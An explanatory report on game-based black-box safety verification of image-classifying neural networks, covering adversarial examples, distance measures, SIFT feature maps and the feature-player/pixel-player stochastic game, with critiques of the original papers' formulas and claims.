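# Feature-guided black-box safety verification of neural networks with stochastic games

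## The problem: finding a network's nearest error by queries alone

Feature-guided black-box safety verification is a family of methods for finding the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. The tester can send inputs to the network and read its outputs, but cannot see its architecture or trained weights. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska introduced the approach for image classifiers in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (preprint 2017, published at the verification conference TACAS in 2018). Wu, Wicker and colleagues extended it in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (preprint 2018, published in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020). This report calls them "the 2018 paper" and "the 2020 paper". Both set up the search as a game in which one player picks a feature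 of the image (a group of pixels that the method handles as a unit) and the other changes pixels inside it.

### What the network returns

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A grey-scale image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, so a dashboard photograph of 112 by 112 pixels needs 37,632. For an input $\alpha$ and each class $c$, the network returns a confidence $N(\alpha,c)$, expressed as a probability. The network's answer, $N(\alpha)$, is the class with the highest confidence.

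An adversarial example is an input that a network puts in a different class from a nearby input it classifies correctly. Wu and colleagues give the example of a German traffic sign that the network correctly classifies as "go right or straight" but, after a slight change to the pixels, classifies as "go left or straight". They grant that such cases are somewhat artificial, since a car's controller would also use other sensors. Even highly accurate networks have adversarial examples. The MNIST network in the 2018 paper classifies more than 99% of digits correctly, and the method still finds adversarial examples for it. Accuracy is an average over ordinary images, so it can be high even when a deliberate search would find errors close to them.

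### Four ways to measure a change

Finding the nearest error requires a way to measure the distance between inputs. The literature mostly uses four distances, all from the $L_k$ family. As an example, we can compare an input with four entries, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), to two altered versions of it, A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9) and B = (0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7).

| Distance | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
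| L0 | how many entries differ | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | the sum of the differences | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| L2 | straight-line (Euclidean) distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.04) = 0.4 |
| L-infinity | the largest single difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A is the smaller change under L0 and L1, but B is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. Which adversarial example is nearest therefore depends on the distance chosen. Wicker and colleagues observe that a small $k$ favours intense changes to a few pixels, that a large $k$ favours faint changes to many, and that no principle singles out one value. None of the four distances tracks human perception very well. Shifting a whole picture one pixel to the left hardly alters how it looks, but it can count as a large change under all four.

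Comparing published distances also requires care, because papers scale them differently. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), the direct predecessor of the game method, reports a stop sign that the network classifies as a speed limit after a change with an L1 distance of 0.045 and an L2 distance of 0.19. By the definitions in the table, L1 can never be smaller than L2, so the two figures must be on different scales. L0 distances for colour images can also differ, because some papers count pixels and others count entries, of which each pixel has three.

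The 2018 paper calls the distance from the original input to an adversarial example *severity*. The term is counterintuitive because low severity means a small change, which reflects worse on the network than a large one.

### Safety at one input

Safety is defined for a given image, distance measure and radius $d$. The network has *non-targeted safety* at that image if every input within distance $d$ gets the same class as the image. It has *targeted safety* for a class $c$ if no input within distance $d$ is classified as $c$. For a photograph of a red traffic light, a tester might care mainly that the network never answers "green", and could accept it sometimes seeing no light at all. A network that makes only the second kind of error has targeted safety for "green" but lacks non-targeted safety. Non-targeted safety is the stronger property because it requires targeted safety for every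 wrong class.

These definitions compare the network's answer with its own earlier answer. They don't describe what a red light is, and nobody has such a description. Instead, they rely on the assumption, which Huang and colleagues state openly, that every image in the neighbourhood is so close to the original that a human would give it the same class. This is reasonable for small $d$ but fails for large $d$, because enough pixel changes turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, and a network that then changes its answer has made no error.

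Instead of fixing $d$ and asking yes or no, one can ask for the distance at which safety gives out. This is the *maximum safe radius*, the distance from the input to its nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathrm{MSR}(\alpha) = \min_{\alpha'} \{\, \|\alpha - \alpha'\|_k \;:\; N(\alpha') \neq N(\alpha) \,\}$$

The targeted version replaces the condition with $N(\alpha') = c$. Wu and colleagues search only up to a chosen distance $d$, and if no adversarial example lies within it, they set the radius to a value just above $d$. The radius applies only to a single image, but averaging it over a test set gives a figure for the network.

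### Found examples and failed searches

If a search finds an adversarial example at distance 0.17, the maximum safe radius is at most 0.17, however the example was found. Anyone can check this by running the network on the image. But a nearer adversarial example may well exist. Huang and colleagues ran two methods on the same handwritten 7. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which uses the network's derivatives to choose pixels, found an image at an L2 distance of 0.17 that the network classified as a 3. Their own search found another "3" at 0.14. So 0.17 was a correct but loose upper bound on the radius, and the experiment does not show whether 0.14 is also loose.

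A search that finds nothing establishes much less, and a small example in the same paper shows why. The network takes the two coordinates of a point in the plane and decides whether the point lies above or below a curve, with more than 99% accuracy. The authors drew a square reaching 1.0 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11) and tested its centre and eight points around it. All nine got the same class, although the square also contains points of the other class. A tested point changed class only when the authors took their search steps in the network's first hidden layer (a stage of computation between input and output).

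More test points would have helped in the plane, but images have too many possible inputs to test. Digital images store each entry as one of 256 levels, so the number of possible images is finite. Yet letting every pixel of an MNIST digit stay the same or move one level up or down gives $3^{784}$ images, around $10^{374}$, and a search can test only a tiny fraction of these. Proving that there is no error among the rest requires a further argument about how the network behaves between the tested inputs. The 2018 and 2020 papers base this argument on a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the network's confidence can change per unit of distance.

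A failure to find adversarial examples shows that a network is safe if the search has run to completion and the network and the size of the steps meet conditions that Wicker and colleagues set out in their paper. Without these qualifications, the statement in their introduction that "the network is safe when the algorithm cannot find adversarial examples" is too strong.

### Access, testing and verification

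The arguments available to a tester depend on how much of the network the tester can see. With *white-box* access, the tester knows the architecture and the trained weights, and can therefore compute the gradients, which show how each entry pushes the confidences up or down. With *black-box* access, the tester can only submit inputs and read the output. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this query access and lists both labels and confidences among the things a query may return. It gives the example of a model that a cloud provider hosts as a service. In this literature, black-box access includes the confidences.

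*Grey-box* access lies between white-box and black-box access, and authors define it differently. Wu and colleagues call their approach grey-box when they choose features by measuring how sensitive the network's answer is to each input entry and grouping the entries by sensitivity. They call it black-box when they extract the features from the image alone, using the image-processing algorithm SIFT.

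*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reserves the word "verification" for techniques that give a provable guarantee with their result. Testing runs the network on many cases to find faults or build confidence. It gives no such guarantee, but it can handle larger networks. Verification is harder to scale because checking even simple input-output properties is usually NP-hard, which means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows explosively with the size of the problem.

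The survey places the game method among those that guarantee a lower and an upper bound on the true value, which hold throughout the computation and tighten as it runs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) lists it among the *incomplete* verification methods. A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. To be complete, it must also never return "unknown" and must report a violation only when there is one. If the bounds on the radius currently stand at 0.1 and 0.5, the game method can certify safety at distance 0.05 and refute it at distance 0.6, but it has no answer yet at 0.3.

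The titles of the two main papers fit this vocabulary. The 2018 title uses the word "testing". That paper contains a safety theorem, but its software computes adversarial examples, which give upper bounds. The 2020 title uses "verification", and by then the software also computed lower bounds.

### From exhaustive search to the game

This line of work began with a white-box method, which Huang and colleagues presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2017 with a tool named DLV (Deep Learning Verification). DLV defines a region around an image and a finite set of small changes, then checks whether any sequence of those changes alters the class. If none does, it carries the region into the next layer of the network, refines the steps, and checks again, until it reaches the output. It computes the regions and steps with a solver for logical formulas, which needs the network's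 code and trained weights.

In return, DLV guarantees that its search will find a misclassification if the region contains one. This holds only if the steps are small enough that no change of class can go undetected within one, and the DLV paper acknowledges that computing such steps is impractical. On VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters for the large ImageNet collection of photographs, the exhaustive search also covered changes to at most 20,000 of the 3,211,264 units in the second layer, under one percent. DLV reported one street sign as safe, but that result covers only those units and steps, and is little evidence that the picture as a whole is safe.

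DLV already used two ingredients of the later game, Monte Carlo tree search and features. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves partly at random, produced the "3" at distance 0.14. Features reduce the number of combinations to search. A region with 30 dimensions and two options for each has $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. Splitting the dimensions into three features of ten, and assuming that the features act independently, reduces this to three searches of 1,024 combinations each. The saving depends entirely on the independence, which Huang and colleagues assume and do not prove.

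A network's internals carry a lot of information, but relying on them has drawbacks. Wicker and colleagues point out that the architecture and parameters can change as a network goes on learning from new data, and a method built on them has to keep up. The model may also be on someone else's server, as in the NIST example. White-box verification also had trouble with large networks. The DLV paper cited a rival constraint-based method that had worked on networks with 300 ReLU units (a common and very simple type of artificial neuron), while by its count the MNIST network had 630,016. A method that only queries the network waits longer for each answer when the network is bigger, but its search is otherwise the same.

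Black-box attacks already existed. In one, Papernot and colleagues queried the network many times, trained a substitute on the answers, and attacked the substitute with white-box tools. This approach depends on adversarial examples transferring from one network to another, and Wicker and colleagues objected that the evidence for this was purely empirical. They wanted a method that needed neither the gradient nor a substitute.

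That leaves the search with no indication of which pixels to change first. A photograph with 37,632 entries has about nine trillion possible sets of three entries to change, not counting the different ways to change them. Features are used to choose where to look first. Wicker and colleagues reason that when any visual system mistakes an object, structural elements of the image must have played a part, and that computer vision had reliable ways of locating such elements long before the current networks. One such method, SIFT, typically finds far fewer features than there are pixels. They call it imprudent to assume that a network relies on the same elements as SIFT, so their search starts from the SIFT features and then adjusts where it looks based on the network's outputs.

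The 2018 paper turned this problem into a two-player game. The 2020 paper added the lower bounds and a further problem, *feature robustness*, which is how large a change it takes to cause an error when an opponent decides which features may be altered. In *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, the abstract of a 2018 lecture, Kwiatkowska describes the aim of the work from DLV to the game as ruling out adversarial examples, which heuristic search cannot do. The lower bounds serve that aim, but they need a Lipschitz constant for the network, which queries do not return, so Wu and colleagues describe the method as "mainly" black-box.

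## How an image is divided into features

The 2018 paper takes its features from the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), which finds small, distinctive spots in an image, called keypoints. Lowe designed SIFT for matching images (*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, 2004), so it should find many of the same keypoints in two photographs of a building taken from different distances and angles.

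### How SIFT finds keypoints

SIFT starts by blurring the image $I$ by different amounts. Each blur replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) $G$ whose width $\sigma$ sets how far the average reaches. Subtracting one blurred image from a slightly more blurred one gives the *difference of Gaussians*:

$$D(x,y,\sigma) = \big(G(x,y,k\sigma) - G(x,y,\sigma)\big) * I(x,y)$$

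The star stands for blurring. Detail much finer than $\sigma$ is missing from both blurred images, and broad smooth areas look the same in both, so the subtraction leaves structures of roughly the size of the blur. Lowe uses three steps for each doubling of $\sigma$, which makes $k = 2^{1/3}$, about 1.26. After each doubling, the algorithm keeps only every second pixel in each row and column and repeats the process on the smaller image, which saves much computation.

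Next, SIFT finds extrema by comparing each value of $D$ with 26 neighbours, eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the images one step finer and one step coarser. It keeps a point if its value is larger than all of them or smaller than all of them. Because the comparison covers scales as well as positions, each extremum has a size as well as a position. For example, a white disc on a black background produces one extremum, at its centre and at the blur that best fits its width.

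The third step is localisation. The true peak usually lies between pixels and between blur levels, so SIFT fits a quadratic function to the neighbouring values and moves the keypoint to the peak of the fit. It then discards low-contrast points, where $|D|$ at the peak is below 0.03 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, because a little noise could remove them. Points along a straight edge may have plenty of contrast, but their position is uncertain because $D$ changes little along the edge. SIFT detects these by comparing how sharply $D$ curves in two perpendicular directions, and rejects points where the ratio exceeds 10. In a photograph of 233 by 189 pixels, Lowe found 832 extrema, of which 729 passed the contrast test and 536 also passed the edge test, leaving one keypoint for every 82 pixels.

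SIFT then gives each keypoint an orientation and a list of 128 numbers describing its surroundings, which are needed for matching but not for the game. Wicker and colleagues keep four numbers per keypoint: its coordinates $x_i$ and $y_i$, its size $s_i$ and its response strength $r_i$. They describe size as the magnitude of a gradient, whereas Lowe defines a keypoint's scale as the width of the blur at which it appears. They derive response strength from how persistently a keypoint shows up across scales, and the nearest quantity in Lowe's account is the contrast $|D|$ at the peak. Their software gets its keypoints from the OpenCV library, so it uses the values that library returns.

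### From keypoints to a probability map

Keypoints alone don't cover the whole picture, and a search restricted to them could miss errors elsewhere. Wicker and colleagues therefore spread each keypoint out into a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on it. For a pixel at $(p_x, p_y)$, the horizontal part is

$$\mathcal{G}_{i,x} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s_i^2}} \exp\!\left(\frac{-(p_x - x_i)^2}{2 s_i^2}\right)$$

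and the vertical part $\mathcal{G}_{i,y}$ has the same form, with $p_y$ and $y_i$. The text of the paper calls $s_i$ the variance, but in this formula it is the standard deviation, so a keypoint of size 4 has a Gaussian about 4 pixels wide and not 2. Each keypoint also gets a weight equal to its share of the total response strength, $\phi_i = r_i / \sum_j r_j$.

The paper then combines the keypoints by multiplication, as $\mathcal{G}_x = \prod_i \phi_i\, \mathcal{G}_{i,x}$, and likewise for $\mathcal{G}_y$. It calls the result a Gaussian mixture model, but a mixture is a weighted sum:

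$$\mathcal{G}(p_x,p_y) = \sum_i \phi_i\, \mathcal{G}_{i,x}\, \mathcal{G}_{i,y}$$

The difference is large even with two keypoints. Suppose a 28 by 28 pixel image has keypoint A at (10, 10), with size 2 and response strength 0.06, and keypoint B at (20, 20), with size 4 and response strength 0.02. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. Under the sum, the map has a tall, narrow peak at A and a low, broad one at B. The peak at A is 12 times as high because A has three times the weight, spread over a quarter of the area.

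Multiplying the two Gaussians replaces them with a single Gaussian centred between them, closer to the narrower one. Here its centre is (12, 12), where there is no keypoint. The weights also have no effect, because they become a constant factor that cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Since the weights are meant to favour strong keypoints, the product sign is almost certainly a misprint.

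The paper also calls the distributions separable, meaning that one can draw a pixel's column and row independently. This is true of each Gaussian but not of their sum. The table compares the sum with a map that mixes the columns and rows separately and then multiplies the results.

| Pixel | Sum of the two Gaussians | Columns and rows mixed separately |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10), keypoint A | 0.0298 | 0.0227 |
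| (20, 20), keypoint B | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| (10, 20), no keypoint | 0.0001 | 0.0038 |

The separate version puts a false peak where A's column crosses B's row, six times as high as the peak at B.

The search that Wicker and colleagues describe in their appendix avoids both problems. One player draws a keypoint according to the weights, and the other draws a pixel from that keypoint's Gaussian. These two stages give the same probabilities as the weighted sum of the Gaussians, and drawing the column and row separately within one Gaussian doesn't change them.

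A Gaussian never reaches zero, so every pixel has some chance of being selected. This matters for the theory because a guarantee about the whole image must cover every pixel. But the chance can be negligible. In the example, the corner pixel (27, 0) would be selected about once in 500 million draws, so a short random search effectively excludes pixels far from any keypoint.

### Adjusting the map to the network

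So far the map depends only on the image, so two different networks would get the same one. Wicker and colleagues start from this map and adjust it using query results. Each play of the game is a series of pixel changes that ends in a misclassification or at the distance limit. The search scores the play by the inverse of the distance from the original image, and credits that score to the choices made during the play. Keypoints that have led to small adversarial changes are then chosen more often.

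The adjustment changes how often the search picks a keypoint, but not where the keypoints are or how wide their Gaussians are. It applies only to moves stored in the search tree. Beyond those, the search finishes each play with random moves chosen using the original SIFT weights. A poor initial map can therefore keep influencing the search for a long time.

To illustrate the adjustment, Wicker and colleagues altered a photograph to make the network assign it to each of four wrong target classes. The network classified it as a crane after 572 pixel changes, a bell after 1,895, a fountain after 2,172 and a castle after 2,553. Wicker and colleagues call the differences between the final maps subtle but crucial. However, they ran the random search only once per target, and two runs with the same target would also have produced somewhat different maps. The example shows that the weights change,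 but it's weak evidence that they shift towards the parts of the picture that matter for a particular class.

### Groups that cover every pixel

Wu and colleagues replaced the overlapping Gaussians with a partition, in which every input entry belongs to exactly one feature. The 2018 paper uses features to reduce the number of dimensions in the search, while Wu and colleagues say they use them only to divide the entries into a small number of groups.

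Feature robustness requires a partition, in which each entry belongs to exactly one feature. If features overlapped, an opponent who ruled out one keypoint would not protect the pixels around it, because a neighbouring keypoint's Gaussian would still reach them.

In the 2020 paper, the choice of partition can affect feature robustness but not the maximum safe radius. For the maximum safe radius, the two players cooperate, so together they can reach any combination of entries, and the grouping affects only the order in which they try them. For feature robustness, a different grouping gives the opponent different options, so the answer can change even if the image and the network stay the same.

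Wu and colleagues present three ways to group the pixels, one of which starts from SIFT. They refer to the 2018 paper for the details, but the Gaussians in that paper overlap, so a partition needs a further rule that assigns each pixel to a single keypoint. An obvious candidate is to choose the keypoint whose weighted Gaussian is highest at that pixel.

Another method, called grey-box, ranks the entries by sensitivity and cuts the ranking into groups. Despite its name, it needs only queries to the network. One can change an entry, record how much the confidences change, restore the entry, and move on to the next. A 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 3,072 entries, so this takes at least 3,072 queries before the game begins. The ranking ignores position, so the groups need not be connected regions. When Wu and colleagues divided a picture of a ship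 into ten groups, the most sensitive groups roughly traced the ship's silhouette, and changing a single entry in any of the top three was enough to cause an error. Testing entries one at a time can miss pairs that are harmless separately but cause an error together, because the ranking would put both entries near the bottom.

The remaining method uses superpixels, which are clusters of nearby pixels with similar colours, as a patch of sky or the side of a car might be. The superpixels are computed with K-means, a standard algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until they settle. Wu and colleagues show a superpixel partition as an example, but their experiments on bounds and their comparison with other tools use the sensitivity groups.

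### Whether salient features are fragile ones

Wicker and colleagues base the feature-guided approach on what they call a key observation, that feature extraction identifies the elements of an image most vulnerable for a visual system such as a neural network. If they are right, searching first where a person would look should quickly find small adversarial changes.

Wicker and colleagues give several reasons for relying on image features. They argue that structural elements must play a part in any visual mistake, and they note that researchers have proposed convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, as models of the primary visual cortex. They also point out that adversarial examples transfer between networks, even though earlier work had found that the gradients of different networks point in unrelated directions. They infer that transferable examples may depend on the image and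 not on a particular network's gradient. Features computed from the image alone would then be a sensible guide for any network.

These reasons don't establish the premise that the most noticeable structure is the easiest place to cause a mistake, though structure may play a part in every mistake. A high-contrast spot could be especially hard to disturb, since a small change leaves most of the contrast in place. The transfer argument suggests that some errors are tied to the image, but they could be tied to parts of it that nobody would notice.

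It is also doubtful that SIFT represents human attention well, although both game papers call it a reasonable proxy for human perception. Lowe chose the settings for finding keypoints by testing which spots the algorithm could find again after rotating, resizing and otherwise distorting 32 images. These tests did not measure what people look at. The game also discards the part of SIFT that does borrow from biology, the 128-number description, which was inspired by a model of neurons in the visual cortex. The edge test removes many points along straight outlines, even though outlines greatly help people recognise shapes.

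Wicker and colleagues are more cautious in their appendix. They write that the search will learn which areas matter even from a random initial map, only more slowly, and that any regular division of the input could replace the keypoints. This makes the premise a claim about speed, which is easy to test, but they report no experiment that tests it.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the features by comparing SIFT keypoints with randomly placed keypoints of the same sizes and strengths, and with a regular grid. The network, images, search algorithm, step size and number of queries would stay the same. If SIFT finds fragile places, its keypoints should lead to smaller adversarial changes than the alternatives. Testing the claim about people would also require comparing the keypoints with maps of where people look.

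The comparisons in the two game papers don't isolate the effect of the choice of features. Wicker and colleagues compare their whole method with other attacks, which differ from it in many other ways too. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the newer software, DeepGame, changed far fewer pixels on average than the older SafeCV. But DeepGame used a different search algorithm as well as sensitivity groups instead of SIFT, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

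The closest thing to a test of the division alone comes from later work on a different kind of attack. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) allows every entry to change by up to 4/255 and tries to cause as many errors as possible within that limit. The search begins by raising every entry by the full amount. It then repeatedly picks a region, reverses the direction of the change there, queries the network, and keeps the reversal unless it weakens the attack. Earlier attacks of this type used rectangular regions.

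To see whether the shape of the regions matters, Oe and colleagues kept the search fixed and varied only the regions, on one network and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with 500 search steps per image. They made the regions with a clustering method that scores pixels by

$$\text{difference in colour} + \alpha \times \text{distance in the image}$$

Setting $\alpha = 10$ gives ordinary superpixels, while at $\alpha = 1000$ position dominates so strongly that the regions become equal squares. The paper tests ten values of $\alpha$, each with and without a rule that regions must be connected. Regions that were both compact and uniform in colour caused the most errors.

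They then compared their complete attack with four existing ones on 19 networks, most of which already had defences against such attacks. After 1,000 steps, its success rate averaged 2.10 percentage points higher than the best existing attack's. After 100 steps, the average gain was 1.65 points, although it did 2.52 points worse on one network, a ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library. Their attack also uses a different search method from the older ones, so superpixels may not account for all of the gain.

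This is decent evidence that how an image is divided affects a black-box search, but it bears only indirectly on the premise of the game. Superpixels cover the whole image, and Oe and colleagues visit them in random order, so a patch of empty sky is treated the same as a face. Their result concerns which pixels should change together, whereas the SIFT map is used to choose where to search first. In the 2018 experiments each move changes a single pixel, so features influence only the order of the search, and a benefit from changing whole regions at once may not carry over. The premise is plausible but so far untested, and the safest reason to use SIFT is that it gives the search a starting point without any queries.

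### Learning from known failures

Features can also help after a network has failed. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which is unrelated to the SafeCV software. SAFE takes test images that a network has misclassified and groups those that likely share a cause.

SAFE feeds each of these images to VGG16, the ImageNet network from the previous section, and extracts 512 numbers. Each number is a "feature", which here means a description of the whole image rather than a group of pixels. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces the 512 numbers to 256. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups images that have many close neighbours and sets isolated ones aside as noise. SAFE counts as black-box because it doesn't use the internals of the network under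 test, although it has full access to VGG16.

In one case, a network that judges the position of a driver's head got 1,580 of 2,825 test images wrong, and SAFE sorted the failures into 20 clusters. In one cluster, the driver's head was turned so that the camera could not see one eye. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that engineers look at about five images per cluster to work out the cause. SAFE then selects new images that resemble the known failures, people label them, and the network trains on them. In this case, SAFE picked 154 images from a pool of 4,103.

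SAFE doesn't alter pixels or search for the nearest error, so it doesn't estimate the safe radius of an image. Its selection step is designed to skip images unlike the failures in the test set, whereas the game starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and searches for an error that no test has found.

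## The game between a feature player and a pixel player

A search for adversarial examples involves repeatedly choosing where in the image to make the next change and what that change should be. Wicker and colleagues give the first decision to a *feature player* (Player I in both game papers) and the second to a *pixel player* (Player II), who take turns. The players' objectives may differ, and different combinations of objectives let the same game address different questions about the network.

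### States, moves and rewards

The game has two kinds of state. When the feature player is to move, the state is the current image $\alpha'$. When the pixel player is to move, it is a pair, the image together with the chosen feature $\lambda$. Play starts at the original image $\alpha$. The feature player's move only records a choice, and the pixel player's move changes the image:

$$T_{\mathrm{I}}(\alpha',\lambda) = (\alpha',\lambda) \qquad\qquad T_{\mathrm{II}}\big((\alpha',\lambda),X,i\big) = \delta_{X,i}(\alpha')$$

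Here $X$ is a set of pixels, $i$ is plus or minus, and $\delta$ raises or lowers every pixel in $X$ by the step size $\tau$, keeping values between 0 and 1. In the 2018 game, a move can change many pixels at once, and it changes a pixel's three colour entries together. Wu and colleagues allow only *atomic* moves, which change one entry by one step, so a larger change takes several turns.

The 2018 experiments used a cruder move that sets a single pixel to 0 or 1. This suits the L0 distance, but under L1 or L2 the search would skip many smaller changes.

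The game ends when the network assigns the image to the target class, or when the image is more than $d$ away from the original. For non-targeted safety, any wrong class counts as the target.

A *strategy* tells a player what to do after every possible course of play. It may involve chance, for example picking one feature with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25. Once both players have a strategy, $\sigma_{\mathrm{I}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{II}}$, every partial play $\rho$ has an expected reward. Wicker and colleagues define it recursively:

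$$R(\rho)=\begin{cases}1/\|\alpha'-\alpha\|_k & \text{if play has ended at } \alpha'\\[4pt] \sum_{\lambda}\sigma_{\mathrm{I}}(\rho)(\lambda)\,R(\rho,\lambda) & \text{if the feature player is to move}\\[4pt] \sum_{X,i}\sigma_{\mathrm{II}}(\rho)(X,i)\,R(\rho,X,i) & \text{if the pixel player is to move}\end{cases}$$

The first line gives the reward at the end of play, which is the inverse of the severity, so a nearer error gets a higher reward. The other two lines average the reward over the possible next moves. For example, if the feature with probability 0.75 leads to a reward of 2 and the other leads to a reward of 4, the expected reward is 2.5. A play that leaves the neighbourhood without an error also gets a reward, but a smaller one than any error inside the neighbourhood would get, because it ends farther away.

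Wu and colleagues keep the recursion but use the distance itself as the reward, so a nearer error gives a smaller number. The two versions rank all plays the same way when no chance is involved, but can rank them differently when it is. Suppose the feature player can choose between a certain error at distance 0.5 and a coin toss between errors at 0.2 and 1.0. The inverse distance is 2 for the certain error and averages 3 for the toss, so the toss is better under the 2018 reward. But the distance averages 0.6 for the toss, so the certain error is better under the newer one.

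### A game with two pixels

The game on a network with two inputs is small enough to solve by hand. The pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1. Class B gets the score $s = (2x_1 + x_2)/3$ and class A gets $1 - s$, with ties going to A. The original image is (0.2, 0.2), so $s$ is 0.2 and the network classifies it as A. Each pixel is a separate feature, the distance is L1, the step size is 0.1 and the distance limit $d$ is 0.6.

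The answer changes to B when $2x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5. At the start it is 0.6, so it has to rise by more than 0.9. Pixel 1 counts double, so the cheapest way is to raise pixel 1 alone, and the maximum safe radius is 0.45. (At exactly 0.45 the scores tie and the answer is still A, but any further increase, however small, tips it.)

The game moves in steps of 0.1, so it cannot stop just past 0.45. It can reach 54 grid inputs within the limit, counting the original, and the network puts only four of them in class B. The nearest is (0.7, 0.2), at distance 0.5. Four steps on pixel 1 and one on pixel 2 cover the same distance but end at (0.6, 0.3), where the two classes tie. If both players seek the nearest error, the best play is therefore five upward moves on pixel 1, and the game returns 0.5. This is a correct upper bound on the true radius of 0.45. Certifying that no error lies much closer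 also requires a Lipschitz constant.

### Helper, obstructer or chance

In the 2018 game, the feature player always looks for the nearest error, while the pixel player can play any of three roles. As a *cooperator*, it maximises the same reward as the feature player. In the two-pixel example, this gives 0.5.

When the pixel player acts as an *adversary*, it minimises the reward. The name is easy to misread, because in work on adversarial examples the adversary normally attacks the network. Here it obstructs the tester by trying to keep the network's output from changing, so "obstructer" is a clearer name. In the two-pixel game, an obstructer can lower whichever pixel the feature player picks. Both pixels eventually reach 0, at distance 0.4 from the original, and further attempts to lower them change nothing. The network outputs A throughout, and the feature player cannot prevent this.

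In the remaining role, which Wicker and colleagues call *nature*, the pixel player has no aim. It draws pixels from the SIFT-based probability map and picks the direction at random. In the two-pixel game only the direction is random, since each feature holds a single pixel. The feature player can still do as well as it would with a helper. If it picks pixel 1 every time, the pixel's value moves up and down at random, cannot fall below 0, and eventually reaches 0.7 with probability 1. The error is again at distance 0.5. Reaching it takes 50 moves on average, compared with 5 with a helper, but the reward depends only on where play ends.

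Wicker and colleagues use these roles to define a *severity interval*. The lower end is the severity of the adversarial example that the search returns with a helper, and the upper end is the severity with an obstructer. They state that the result with a chance player lies in between. This ordering is reasonable for optimal play, since a helper or an obstructer could always use the chance player's strategy if it had no better one. However, they define the ends by what the search returns before it stops, and a search that stops early may not have found the best play for either role.

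A more basic problem is that the upper end of the interval is infinite if the image has even one pixel that the obstructer can move back and forth without causing an error. The Gaussian of every SIFT feature covers the whole image, so the obstructer can reply to any choice of feature with that same pixel, raising it on one turn and lowering it on the next. The image then never gets more than one step away from the original, and the feature player never reaches an error.

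Separate features make this harder for the obstructer, because the feature player can keep switching between them. With ten features, the obstructer needs a harmless pixel in each, and up to ten pixels may be one step from their original values at once. If the steps are small, the total change is usually still tiny.

So for almost any image, the interval gives no more information than its lower end alone. A program could still print a finite upper end, but that number would mostly reflect the search's random moves and stopping rules. Wicker and colleagues use only the helper in their experiments, apart from the random moves that the search uses to finish its trial plays.

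### Plays that never end

An obstructer that undoes its own moves also contradicts the claim, made in both papers, that every infinite play reaches a point where it can stop. Wicker and colleagues write that this is "not hard to see". Wu and colleagues repeat the claim and add, correctly, that atomic moves rule out smaller and smaller steps. But play can also go on forever by moving back and forth in steps of constant size.

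Some choices by the feature player leave the pixel player with no reply that produces an error or takes the image outside the limit. Suppose that $d$ is 1 in the two-pixel game, and that the feature player always picks pixel 2. The pixel player can raise this pixel to 1 at most. The image is then (0.2, 1), at distance 0.8, and $s$ is about 0.47, so the answer is still A.

The reward formula assigns no value to plays that never end, because it works backwards from the end of play. A simple fix is to adopt the convention in Zielonka's course notes, *Simple Stochastic Games* (2018), which give a payoff of 0 to plays that never reach a final state. This works for the 2018 reward because the feature player should get the worst result when play finds no error, and 0 is the worst result under that reward.

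The same convention of giving endless plays a payoff of 0 would not work in the 2020 game, because the pixel player tries to minimize the distance and endless play would be its best result. Endless plays must instead get the value that Wu and colleagues already use when there is no adversarial example within the limit, which is slightly more than $d$.

One could also forbid moves that bring an entry back towards its original value. This would not change the result with a helper, since the shortest route to an error never includes such moves, but it would change the game with an obstructer by removing the obstructer's best defence.

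### What is stochastic about the game

Shapley (1953) introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games*. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Play moves among finitely many states. In each state, both players choose an action at the same time. The state and the two actions determine how much one player pays the other and the probabilities of the possible next states.

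Shapley also required a positive chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players do. Play then ends with probability 1 and expected payoffs are finite, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains in its entry *Stochastic game*. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) states that if no single payment exceeds $M$ and the chance of stopping is always at least $p$, the expected total is at most $M/p$. With payments of up to 1 and a 10% chance of stopping, this bound is 10. The image game has no such stopping rule, so endless play is a problem for it.

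The image game also differs in that its players take turns, so only one of them moves in each state. Such *turn-based* games are a standard special case. More importantly, moves in the image game have no random outcomes. Raising a pixel by 0.1 always gives the same new image, and the network always classifies that image the same way. Chance matters only if a player chooses moves at random. The 2018 paper calls its game stochastic because strategies may be random and the pixel player may be chance itself. Wu and colleagues drop the chance player, though they still allow random strategies.

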